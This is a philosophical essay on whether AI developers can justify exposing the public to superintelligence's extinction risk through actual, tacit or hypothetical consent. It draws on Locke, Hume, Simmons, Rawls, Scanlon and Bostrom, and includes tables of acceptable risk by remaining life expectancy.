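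In a simple model, people now alive have on average about 40 years left without superintelligence. They have about 1,400 if superintelligence goes well and medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once rather than never raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, so *x* must be below about 97%. If a good outcome adds only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33%.

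These are averages, whereas the heart patient decides only about their own body. If a successful launch adds 20 years of life, someone with five years left would benefit from a launch at any risk below 80%, while someone with sixty years left would benefit only below 25%. At a risk of 50%, their interests conflict, but the same launch decision applies to both. If each could veto whatever endangers them, the younger person could forbid the launch and the older person could forbid delaying it.

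But the older person's veto depends on the idea that delay *imposes* a risk. According to Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012), imposing a risk usually means that one party creates a danger by acting, while the other is merely somewhere they are entitled to be. Steigleder grants that this can be too simple, because the person in danger sometimes contributes to it through where they are or how they behave. Still, the usual sense works fairly well for a company that declines to build superintelligence, and in that sense the company imposes no risk. The company has not given anyone heart disease, and a person who dies of it is no worse off than if the company had never existed.

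The dying may still have a claim to help, since Steigleder thinks that rights can include a right to assistance. But such a claim is more limited than the right to refuse. A patient who needs a new heart can refuse any operation but, as Eyal notes, has no right to demand an organ meant for someone further up the waiting list. The older person is likewise demanding a rescue, and it would risk the life of the younger person, who refuses that danger.

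A government that bans superintelligence is harder to describe as merely holding back, because it stops people who are willing to attempt a rescue. Blocking an ambulance usually wrongs the patient waiting for it, but it would not be wrong to stop one whose only route lay through a crowd. If the people exposed to AI are entitled to refuse the risk, a ban protects them as stopping the ambulance protects the crowd.

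So the symmetry is weaker for AI than Bostrom's comparison suggests. It does hold in other cases, such as when a country closes its nuclear plants and creates new dangers by burning more coal. With AI, there are also more options than launching now or never. Bostrom models delays too, and for most settings he finds that the best delay is a few years at most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that ordinary medical research and narrower AI tools could bring many of the cures without the danger. They expect superintelligence built in a hurry to kill the sick along with everyone else. That is far from certain, but their point about consent doesn't depend on it. As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they would endanger their families for the chance of a cure, or asked the families whether they would accept that danger.

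### Why it matters that nobody can leave

A hospital can respect one patient's refusal and still treat everyone else in the ward. Medicine can let each patient decide largely because one patient's refusal takes nothing away from the others. Häggström quotes Hansson's view that a procedure which "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" should not be called informed consent.

Public programmes vary in how far they let one person opt out. An adult who refuses a vaccine avoids its side effects, while neighbours who accept it still get its protection. The law may penalise refusal, and other people's vaccinations still affect the refuser, but mostly for the better, because fewer people can pass on the disease. Someone who objects to fluoride in the water supply can buy bottled water or a filter, but a poor family may struggle to afford either, so a water company could not treat people's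 continued use of tap water as proof that they had agreed.

The risk from aircraft overhead is closer to the AI case. A person who never flies cannot stop planes from flying over their house, and moving away from the flight path reduces the danger but does not remove it. Consent does little to justify this risk. A better justification is that the risk to any one person on the ground is tiny and that person benefits from living in a country with airports. A crash would also leave nearly everyone else alive to investigate it and change the rules.

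No one can move away from a global catastrophe. A person on a remote island who has never touched a computer faces the same risk of extinction as the head of an AI company. People can turn down the benefits of AI but not this risk. A less discussed problem is that a dying patient who would gladly gamble on superintelligence cannot gamble alone, because the attempt puts everyone else's life at stake. People therefore cannot each decide for themselves whether to take the risk, as patients in a hospital can.

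The impossibility of opting out also weakens some proposed substitutes for individual consent. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* proposes that a democratically legitimate body approve a new technology on everyone's behalf. Since a majority might sacrifice a few people for the common good, the framework adds protections, including the ability to withdraw from the experiment. Nobody could withdraw from an experiment that might end in human extinction, so the approval would lack one of its main safeguards.

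### What could replace the veto

One way to rescue the veto is to limit it to grave risks, so that you could stop me from running a nuclear reactor but not from driving a car. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines such a threshold as a way to keep a right against risk from ruling out all ordinary activity. Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but AI may not be a borderline case. Hansson reports that proposed thresholds for concern about a risk of death are usually one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that it is hard to find any above one in 10,000. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is at least a thousand times that last figure.

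Steigleder distinguishes two kinds of risk without setting a numerical threshold. Some risks are so much a part of ordinary action that forbidding them all would take away people's freedom. Others threaten well-being so seriously that permitting them all would leave people unprotected, and anyone who imposes one of these needs a sufficient reason. Driving plausibly belongs to the first kind and a chance of extinction to the second. *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* proposes a "Vulnerability Veto", which demands caution about losses to the most vulnerable but gives them no actual veto.

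Limiting the veto to grave risks would permit everyday activities, but it would still let one person block a project that is both dangerous and necessary. Suppose an asteroid will probably kill most of humanity, and a mission to deflect it has a 1% chance of sending a fragment into a city that would otherwise have escaped. Any one resident of that city could stop the mission, which can't be right. Even in medicine, Eyal's statement of the consent requirement makes an exception where respecting a refusal would put third parties in severe jeopardy, and a defender of the veto could add the same exception. The argument would then be about whether AI is more like the mission, a risk taken to prevent a greater harm, or more like the asteroid itself.

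Hansson drops the veto altogether and looks for a rule that still treats each person as more than an entry in a sum. The search goes through five versions:

1. A risk is acceptable if a greater benefit outweighs it. This lets a factory poison its neighbours for the profit of people far away.
2. The benefit must go to the person at risk. This forbids nearly all traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for me.
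3. A shared system also counts, if its members run the same risk and each gains from it overall. This permits driving, but not the exchange of one sort of risk for another. I may live near a factory whose product you use, while you live near one whose product I use.
4. Any social system of risk-taking will do, so long as it works to the person's advantage. This allows the exchange between the two factories, but also a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
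5. The system must also be equitable.

The last version, Hansson's preliminary proposal, would require a developer to show what justifies exposing a particular person, Ms Smith in Hansson's example, to AI's risks. Showing that AI's total benefits exceed its total risks would not be enough.

Hansson's rule lets someone else conclude that the system is fair and good for Ms Smith without asking her. Suppose that AI companies guaranteed everyone an equal share of the benefits. On Bostrom's figures for very long lives, the system would then raise nearly everyone's life expectancy even at a 90% risk of extinction. If advantage is measured by life expectancy, the rule would seem to allow it. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, and some very old or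 very sick people would surely disagree. But it shows that what counts as an advantage depends on what people value, so the rule can hardly be applied to a gamble this large without asking them, or at least arguing about what they would reasonably accept.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent against Hansson. Varelius thinks that a veto can sometimes be appropriate even in collective decisions, and that where it isn't, each person's share of the decision should match what they have at stake. A landowner should not be able to block the use of a field that means nothing to her if other people need it to survive. This is attractive for a local project such as a dam, because a family whose house would be flooded gets more say than a distant customer who wants cheaper electricity.

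Varelius's proposal changes much less when the risk is extinction. Everyone has a life at stake, so the shares are roughly equal and the result looks like an ordinary vote. The proposal could give more weight to the young or the sick, but someone would have to choose how much, and that choice could decide the outcome. Wherever the proposal replaces the veto, one person can no longer block the risk by refusing, and a person who had a fair share of the decision and lost has still not agreed to it.

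Others would keep the requirement of consent but let strong reasons override a refusal. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue this for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. Critics hold that nobody should attempt it without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak reply that a refusal can be overridden when it comes from the main contributors to climate change. This has some force, since a country that has done much to heat the planet is badly placed to forbid a remedy that others need, especially if it goes on emitting.

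The argument works better against governments than against citizens, since a child in a high-emitting country has emitted very little. It also makes the right to refuse depend on a judgment of blame, and countries that want to go ahead would be tempted to judge in their own favour. It hardly carries over to AI. The people who refuse the risk of superintelligence did not cause cancer or old age, so they have not forfeited their say, though the conduct of the companies creating the danger may count against those companies.

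A defender of AI could appeal to the size of its benefits rather than to questions of blame. Steigleder accepts that a more important right can take priority over a less important one, so we may use someone's property to save a life if the owner can survive without it. But he also holds that one person may not be sacrificed for others, however many they are. Developing AI is not a clear case of sacrifice, because developers don't intend anyone's death. It also differs from using someone's property, because the person who refuses the risk stands to lose their life, which is the same thing a patient hopes AI will save.

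Overriding a person's refusal does not amount to getting their consent, even when the override is justified. Hansson holds that the right against risk is overridden in such cases, not cancelled, which would normally leave the person with a further claim, such as to an apology or compensation. The builders of a dam, for example, can pay the families whose valley they flood. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so anything owed to those who refuse would have to be provided before the risk is taken.

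Häggström thinks AI companies must still ask for consent despite these difficulties. *Full speed ahead!* calls for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström is right that companies still have to ask even if not everyone can agree, because a duty that can't be met in full should still be met as far as possible.

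Rejecting unanimity as a requirement doesn't show that a majority's agreement is enough, or even that it is the right thing to ask for. Häggström has a separate reason for wanting majority agreement. Even if the companies' plans succeed and nobody dies, they are likely to cause havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society, and doing that to people without their democratic consent looks unjust. Someone who rejects the extinction story, as Ball does, could also accept this reason.

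## Tacit consent through use, residence and market choices

A defender of AI developers could say that the developers don't need to ask most people for permission, because most people have already given it by using chatbots, living in countries that let companies build AI, and buying those companies' products and shares. This would be tacit consent, which is as binding as express consent when it is real. Philosophers have argued about tacit consent for over three centuries, because hardly anyone has ever expressly agreed to be governed.

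### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The English philosopher John Locke held in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only a person's own consent can subject them to a government. To show that people had given it, he counted much ordinary conduct as tacit consent. He argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highway consents to its government and must obey its laws while doing so.

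Locke's time limit on tacit consent is awkward for AI developers. Someone who has consented to a government only by owning land can sell the land and be free of the obligation. If using a chatbot were consent in the same sense, it would end when the user cancelled the subscription, but the user would still face the same chance of extinction as before.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe obedience by birth, he argued, so it would be absurd to treat their staying as agreement. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages also has no free choice to leave. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by remaining on board.

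Hume argued that people tacitly consent to something only if they believe it depends on their choice. People who think AI is coming whatever they do are therefore not choosing it by going along with it. They may be wrong that it is inevitable, since people have so far held back from cloning humans. Hume also compared living under a government to being carried aboard a ship while asleep, when the only way to leave is to jump into the sea and drown. This comparison fits AI even better than it fits government, because nowhere is free of extinction risk. For the same reason, no one can give what Hume thought was the truest tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws.

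### When silence counts

Silence is sometimes consent all the same. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a chairman who tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. They have all consented, as surely as if they had shouted "aye", and they now have to turn up on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for treating silence this way:

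1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do it.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person.

A chairman who asked objectors to cut off an arm would break the last two conditions. Milder pressure is compatible with consent, so a member who keeps quiet for fear of losing a lift to the station has still consented.

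Simmons also thinks that nobody can consent without intending to. T. R. Edward disputes this with a version of the boardroom example in which one member has stopped listening. That member may still have to attend on Tuesday, since directors are supposed to pay attention and their colleagues will plan around their silence. But this depends on the member's job and on the stakes being low. If the chairman had proposed a risk to the members' lives, few people would hold the inattentive member to it.

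Simmons argues that Locke confused consent with conduct that has similar effects. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to, because it would be unfair to enjoy the game and ignore its rules. Locke's traveller might owe obedience for the same reason, or out of gratitude.

The duty of fair play, as John Rawls defined it, arises in a just scheme where people give up some liberty to produce a benefit, and the benefit depends on nearly everyone doing their part. A developer could appeal to this duty to argue that people who enjoy AI's benefits should bear their share of its risks. But a chatbot is a service that a company sells. Someone who has never used it owes nothing, and a user who pays for it and follows the rules has plausibly done everything fairness requires.

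### Living where AI is legal

Residence meets none of the five conditions. No government has told its residents that by staying they accept the risks of AI, and none has set a period for objecting or a date when that period ends. People can write to their representatives or join a protest, but there is no convention that those who do neither have agreed.

A government could create such a convention. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens say that any adult who dislikes them may take his property and leave, and that whoever stays has agreed to obey. The political theorist Joseph Tussman defended a modern version, arguing that a choice can be voluntary even if the alternative is unpleasant. Simmons replies that people can't take with them what most of them value above all, their home, family and friends. Leaving may therefore mean losing so much that staying is never a sign of consent. Moving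 to another country also wouldn't remove the danger from AI.

*Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) abandons residence as a sign of consent and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This definition is more promising for governments, because citizens can march, strike or found a party without emigrating. It helps AI developers less, because there is plenty of active dissent about AI, including Coxon's posts. It would also count the people who know least among those who most reliably consent, since a farmer who has never heard of superintelligence does not dissent from it.

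### Using a chatbot

The journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox in 2024 that widespread use of AI products doesn't prove that the public consents to what AI companies are doing. Some people take it as proof, citing figures such as the 100 million users ChatGPT had within two months of its launch. Samuel replied that consent has to be informed, and that many users know little about AI's downsides, such as the energy it consumes. People also use technologies they would rather avoid. Samuel stayed on the social network X only because journalists are expected to be there, and others take up AI for fear of falling behind at work. Samuel also argued that using a particular AI system doesn't mean agreeing to the larger project of building machines that surpass humans.

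The objection that people don't know about the risk was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the warnings have since reached far more people. But many of those people may not believe the warnings, and people who dismiss a risk have not agreed to take it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) observed that most people ignore or dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity because it seems too ludicrous.

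Pressure at work invalidates the consent of some AI users but not all. An employee who would be sacked for refusing to use AI is in roughly the same position as a board member who would be sacked for objecting. Someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list is under no pressure, and a freelancer who fears losing clients is in between.

Samuel's last point is the most important, although the contrast with "narrow" AI, built for a single task such as translation, doesn't quite fit chatbots that draft letters, write code and plan meals. People who use a chatbot have not agreed to whatever the company builds next. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that companies like OpenAI and Meta want to go beyond conversational chatbots and build superintelligence. Users' fees help pay for that, but buying access to a chatbot does not give the company permission to expose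 them to the risks of superintelligence.

Simmons's first condition is a problem for claims of tacit consent even where Samuel's points don't apply. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. Logging in can't count as agreement if nobody asked the question. Many people can easily avoid logging in, but no company counts that as an objection.

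The argument from use is stronger when the user is informed and under no pressure. A woman might read Hubinger's estimate, believe it, and pay for the best model every month because she hopes its successors will cure her mother's dementia. She knows exactly where her money goes, and she would accept the risk if a company asked her to. It seems pedantic to insist that she hasn't consented merely because nobody asked.

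The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's definition of consent might cover her, since it doesn't require an intention to consent. In an example from *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, a notice tells visitors that everyone who enters a park must keep certain rules. Visitors can consent to the rules by entering, even if they go in only to enjoy themselves. They need only believe that entering will change what another party may or must do, that it will do so because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way.

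Even the enthusiast probably fails this test, because she believes her subscription pays for research, not that it gives the company permission to endanger her life. A company could try to change that with a notice on the login page, but someone who reads the notice and closes the page is still exposed to the risk. The park's owner can set terms because visitors who dislike them can avoid them by staying outside.

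Still, the enthusiast could turn her approval into consent by expressing it, and a company that plainly asked its users for consent might get it from millions of them. Their consent would not cover people who had not agreed, such as the enthusiast's mother.

### Buying and investing

Buying a chatbot subscription usually suggests that the customer values the service more than the money, but it doesn't show that they accept the risk, because cancelling would barely reduce it. Suppose a billion customers together cause a 10% chance of extinction, and each contributes equally. One cancellation then lowers the chance by one in ten billion. Someone who thinks the risk is outrageous may still sensibly pay 20 dollars a month for help with their work.

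Buying shares in an AI company is even weaker evidence of consent to a risk of extinction than using its products, although investors know more than most customers and have put enormous sums into AI despite its makers' warnings. A person choosing between those shares and government bonds would lose everything in the catastrophe either way, so the choice depends only on how each would perform if humanity survives. An investor who puts the risk at 20% and one who puts it at zero could therefore buy the same shares at the same price. Many other people own AI shares only because a pension fund bought them, so they do not meet Simmons's first condition.

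### Starr's accident records

A more ambitious argument is to infer people's consent to a risk from how they behave towards other dangers, a method economists call revealed preference. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used it to study how much risk society accepts in return for the benefits of technology. He assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to guide future decisions.

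Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote three results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk grew roughly with the cube of the benefit. And people seemed to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease.

Taken at face value, these results count against the developers. About 1% of Americans died each year in Starr's time, most of them from disease. If people accept voluntary risks up to about that level, they would accept involuntary risks up to about a thousandth of it, or one in 100,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is about a thousand times higher than that. The developers' best answer is the cube rule, under which a technology with ten times the benefit may carry a thousand times the risk.

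The data do not support Starr's rule for how acceptable risk rises with benefit. Starr had based it partly on miners' wages, which were higher where accidents were more common. Otway and Cohen subtracted the two dollars an hour that a coal miner would have earned for the work alone, and found that the remaining danger pay rose nearly in proportion to the risk. For Starr's voluntary activities, they found that risk grew with benefit to the power of 1.8. His involuntary curve had only four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. Without that point, the best fit was a sixth power. A tenfold benefit would therefore justify about 10 times the risk according to the mining data, about 63 times according to the voluntary activities, and a million times according to the three remaining involuntary points.

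Otway and Cohen also thought the factor of 1,000 was speculative, although they agreed that it matters whether people can control or avoid a risk. Starr had classified driving as an involuntary risk, which shows how much the result depends on which risks are counted as voluntary.

A deeper problem is that people may live with a risk they don't accept. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally judged the current risks unacceptably high. They saw little systematic relation between the activities' current risks and benefits, but would accept higher risks from more beneficial activities. So Starr may have been right that people will take more risk for more benefit, but wrong that accident records show how much. The sample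 was small and far from typical of the country, but it is enough to show that this happens.

Governments' choices are no better as evidence of consent. Zeckhauser and Viscusi observe in *Risk within reason* that a society may set strict emission standards yet ignore how haphazardly its nuclear weapons plants are run. They think society seems reluctant to look closely at the bargains it has struck, which makes it hard to infer that people have considered and accepted the risks.

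In *Risk and Consent*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (1982) had some sympathy with the search for substitutes for consent. He thought consent was the most promising justification for centralised decisions that impose risks, but impossible to obtain from large numbers of people. But he also doubted that values can be carried over from one domain to another, a doubt Wong takes from him, and he applied it to market choices. Shoppers decide what to risk for themselves, while citizens have to consider what anyone may do to other people, so a smoker can consistently vote to ban smoking in schools. Wong adds that inferring consent in this way gives power to the experts who measure the risks, since they can announce what the public has agreed to without asking it.

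### The price of a roofer's risk

The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes studies, most prominently by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, in which American workers earned about $61 more a year for each extra one-in-100,000 risk of death. At that rate, a roofer whose job adds a one-in-10,000 chance of death each year would earn an extra $610. Multiplying $61 by 100,000 gives $6.1 million per life, and government agencies build on such figures when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost.

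The same multiplication gives a price of $61,000 for a 1% chance of death and $6.1 million for certain death. But hardly anyone would agree to die for $6.1 million. The price of each extra bit of risk must therefore rise steeply somewhere above a one in 10,000 chance of death, though we can't tell where from the roofer's wage.

Even if $61,000 were the right price for a 1% risk to the roofer alone, it would be far too low for a 1% risk to everyone. If the roofer dies in a fall, the children still have the wages and other people to bring them up. The same roofer would surely want much more to accept a 1% chance that the children die too. Eight billion separate 1% risks would kill about 80 million people, and a single 1% risk shared by everyone has the same expected number of deaths, but its bad outcome leaves no survivors and no later generations. Danger pay can't measure how much people mind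 that difference, because roofers aren't paid to accept a risk that everyone shares.

The roofer also chose the job. People terrified of heights do other work, so the $610 reflects the preferences of those who mind the danger less. The risk from AI falls just as heavily on the people who mind it most, and no one pays them for it. Giving $61,000 to each of eight billion people would cost $488 trillion, about four times what the world produces in a year.

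## Hypothetical consent and what reasonable people would accept

The subscriber who hopes that AI will cure her mother's dementia would accept the risk if a company asked her, but no company has. A defender of the developers could argue that if any reasonable person would agree to the risk, developers may go ahead as though everyone had agreed. This appeal to hypothetical consent suits a risk to eight billion people because nobody has to contact them, and it could extend to people who don't exist yet. How much it justifies depends on whose agreement the defender means.

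### The patient, the contractor and the objector

A surgeon treating an unconscious crash victim has to guess what this particular patient would consent to. If the surgeon learns that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness, the surgeon should expect her to refuse a blood transfusion, however strong the medical reasons for it.

Even people who know a patient well can misjudge what the patient wants. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them systematically underestimated this reluctance. An AI company knows far less about the people it exposes to risk than these decision-makers knew about the patients.

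Political philosophers more often ask what imaginary people would choose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls pictured people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their age, wealth, talents or values, so that nobody could rig the principles in their own favour. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst position they might end up in. He believed such caution makes sense when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can secure anyway, and face some outcomes they could hardly accept.

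The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device but argued that a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone would pick whatever gives the highest average well-being. He objected to Rawls's caution with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull job at home and a much better one in Chicago. The flight to Chicago might crash, so someone who considers only the worst outcome must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

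The parties to Rawls's social contract choose a society's basic institutions, but a critic of AI could apply his reasoning to technology. Nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and few people could accept extinction. But many people, such as parents whose child has an incurable disease, care a great deal about the possible gains, so Rawls's case for extreme caution is weaker here than it first looks.

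T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) does not use the veil of ignorance. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People know who they are, and each compares their own complaint with the complaints others would have under a different principle. Small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one. In Scanlon's example, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and suffering painful shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuers should free him at once, even if that interrupts the broadcast for millions of viewers.

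Wong notes that the imaginary choosers don't have to be so idealised. We could ask what people would agree to given the unequal power and scarce resources of the actual world, where somebody will decide about geoengineering. But a country might then agree to a dangerous scheme because it was too poor to refuse, and an agreement like that does little to justify the scheme.

### What the agreement adds to the reasons

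The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection in a 1973 article on Rawls. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose on Monday I would have sold you a painting for $100 because I didn't know its value. On Tuesday I find out it is worth a fortune. You can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that I would have agreed on Monday. A developer who argued that people would have accepted the risks of AI before they heard the warnings would be making much the same argument as the buyer.

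Dworkin also explained why hypothetical agreements can still seem persuasive. Two people are playing poker when they discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other is winning and refuses. It is natural to tell the winner that he would have agreed before the game to abandon any such hand. He never made that agreement, and the point of the remark is that abandoning the hand is obviously fair, which one could say without mentioning any agreement.

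Wong applies the same worry to geoengineering. If hypothetical consent gets its force from the values built into the imaginary choice, we can appeal to those values directly, and the consent is redundant. Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar objection to Scanlon, saying she could not believe that what makes torturing babies wrong is that certain principles would forbid it.

Cynthia Stark defended hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) by separating obligation from justification. Dworkin's examples show that an imaginary agreement can't oblige people as a promise can. It may still help to justify a principle, by showing that the people who live under it have reason to accept it. The appeal to agreement also adds something to a list of reasons, because it affects which reasons count. If a policy has to be acceptable to each person, nobody can defend it merely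 by adding up small gains to millions of others, as the technician's case shows.

This is a good defence of hypothetical consent, but it changes what the developers are arguing. If they rely on what reasonable people would accept, they accept that people have not consented and claim that something else justifies the risk. That claim may be right, but they have to support it with evidence about risks and benefits, and they can't tell someone who refuses that he has agreed.

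In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) gives hypothetical consent a larger role in some cases. He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation is living in accordance with one's deepest commitments. Acting on a guess about what someone would want can keep what happens to her in line with her commitments, but it can't give her the final say. This explains why a surgeon should consider an unconscious patient's religion, and why the surgeon's guess about what she would want no longer matters once she wakes up and refuses.

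Most adults at risk from AI could be asked for their consent. On Enoch's distinction between having the final say and non-alienation (living by one's own commitments), developers who act on a guess about those adults' values still deny them the final say, even if the guess is accurate. Non-alienation could matter more for people who cannot be asked, but developers would then need to know something about those people's commitments, and "a reasonable person" has no particular commitments.

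### Risks that fall on people separately or together

Scanlon's test seems at first to forbid far too much. Suppose a disease will kill one child in 10,000, and a vaccine against it will kill one in a million. Among a million children, the vaccine prevents about 100 deaths and causes about one. The parents of the child it kills have as serious a complaint as anyone could have. If we compare complaints after the event and can't add them together, it is hard to see how the health authority could answer those parents.

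Contractualists such as Johann Frick and James Lenman reply that we should ask what we can justify to each person at the time of the decision. At that time, every child can expect the vaccination to cut their chance of death from 100 in a million to one in a million, so no child has a reason to object. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Frick applies this to a harder choice. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first will certainly save them all but leave each with a lasting impairment. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if the authority chooses the second vaccine, but Frick argues that it may do so because the gamble is in every child's interest.

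Judging risks in advance can also permit too much. Drawing lots to choose a victim for a fatal medical experiment might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick answers that the experimenters must be able to justify every stage of the plan, and after the draw they would have to justify killing an identifiable person who has every reason to object. Developing AI includes no such stage, so if AI improved each person's prospects, this kind of contractualism might allow it without anyone's consent.

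But the vaccine case differs from AI because the children's risks are separate, so the authority can be almost sure that about 999,000 of them will be well. If there were instead a 0.1% chance that the vaccine would kill all million children, each child would face the same risk and the expected number of deaths would still be 1,000, but in the bad case nobody would have gained anything. Doctors can also stop a vaccination programme after the first few deaths, whereas a single catastrophe leaves no time to learn from it.

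People care about what happens to their children as well as to themselves. If a mother and her two children each face an independent 1% risk of death, the chance that all three die is one in a million. If they instead face a single 1% risk of an event that would kill them all, that chance is 1%. A mother who would accept the independent risks for the sake of a cure could reasonably refuse the shared one.

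One advantage of a shared risk is that nobody dies while others prosper. In the vaccine programme, the parents of the children who die have to watch other families benefit, which some people would find unfair. But this advantage seems small when the shared risk is extinction. Contractualists can still judge risks in advance, but they then have to include more in a person's prospects than that person's own chance of survival.

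### How many years to stake

Suppose that someone expects to live another *L* years, that a successful launch of superintelligence would add *B* years, and that a failed one would kill them at once. If *p* is the probability of failure, they can expect (1 − *p*)(*L* + *B*) years with a launch and *L* years without one. The launch raises their life expectancy if *p* is below *B*/(*L* + *B*).

The table gives this limit for people at three stages of life. The last column uses Bostrom's assumption that success would give everyone about 1,400 more years, whatever their age.

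| Years left without a launch | 1 year gained | 5 years gained | 20 years gained | 1,400 years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 33% | 67% | 99% |
| 40 | 2% | 11% | 33% | 97% |
| 75 | 1% | 6% | 21% | 95% |

If success would add 20 years of life, any risk between 21% and 67% is in the interest of a person with ten years left but against the interest of a child with 75. Asking whether "a reasonable person" would accept a 40% risk hides this conflict, because the answer depends on that person's age. If success brought 1,400 years, the conflict would almost disappear, but the argument would then depend on a very optimistic medical forecast.

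The theories of hypothetical agreement settle the conflict differently. Suppose one person has ten years left and two children have 75, all three again have 20 years to gain, and the risk is 30%. A launch raises the older person's expected years from 10 to 21 and lowers each child's from 75 to 66.5. The average falls from 53.3 to 51.3, so a chooser like Harsanyi's, counting only years, would refuse. Comparing the largest individual complaints favours the launch, because the older person would lose 11 expected years if it were refused, while each child would lose only 8.5 if it went ahead. A chooser who looks only at the worst outcome would refuse however small the risk.

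These are crude versions of the theories. Scanlon, for example, does not measure complaints only in years, and the child may have a stronger complaint because the launch would impose a danger on her, whereas the older person is asking for a rescue. But the example shows that a company can't say what reasonable people would accept without first choosing a theory, and at a 30% risk that choice determines the answer.

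The formula also leaves out things that matter to most people, such as other people's lives. A grandmother with ten years left who cares about her grandchild's 75 years as much as her own should compare 85 years with 125, so her limit falls from 67% to 32%. If the grandchild cares equally about her, the child's limit rises from 21% to 32%. Bostrom suggests that such concerns may roughly cancel out, since people love their parents as well as their children. But they cancel out only if the affection is about equally strong in both directions, and many grandparents would give up far more for a grandchild than they would want the child to give up for them.

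The calculation also leaves out descendants. Someone who wants humanity to continue has more to lose than their own remaining years. Bostrom also observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though it leaves their expected years unchanged. He accounts for this risk aversion with a utility curve from health economics. Applying the same curve to plain years lowers the older person's limit from 67% to 56% and the child's from 21% to 16%.

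The formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that a badly aligned superintelligence, or one that served only a few powerful people, might leave everyone else in inescapable servitude. Including outcomes worse than death would lower every figure in the table.

### Published limits

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson said that his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 2%. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger, although he then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2% as well. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

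Häggström's version of the trade, in which AI might save people from other dangers, is easier to defend to strangers, since nearly everyone wants to survive and far fewer would risk their children's lives to learn the answers to deep questions. Häggström declines to name a personal limit but puts it well below the current risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before deploying a system. Aaronson's 2% is the risk he himself would accept, and he doesn't claim to speak for anyone else.

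In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; a version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept. In one of his models, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra money stops making people better off, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, while if it is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling however much income grows.

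| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

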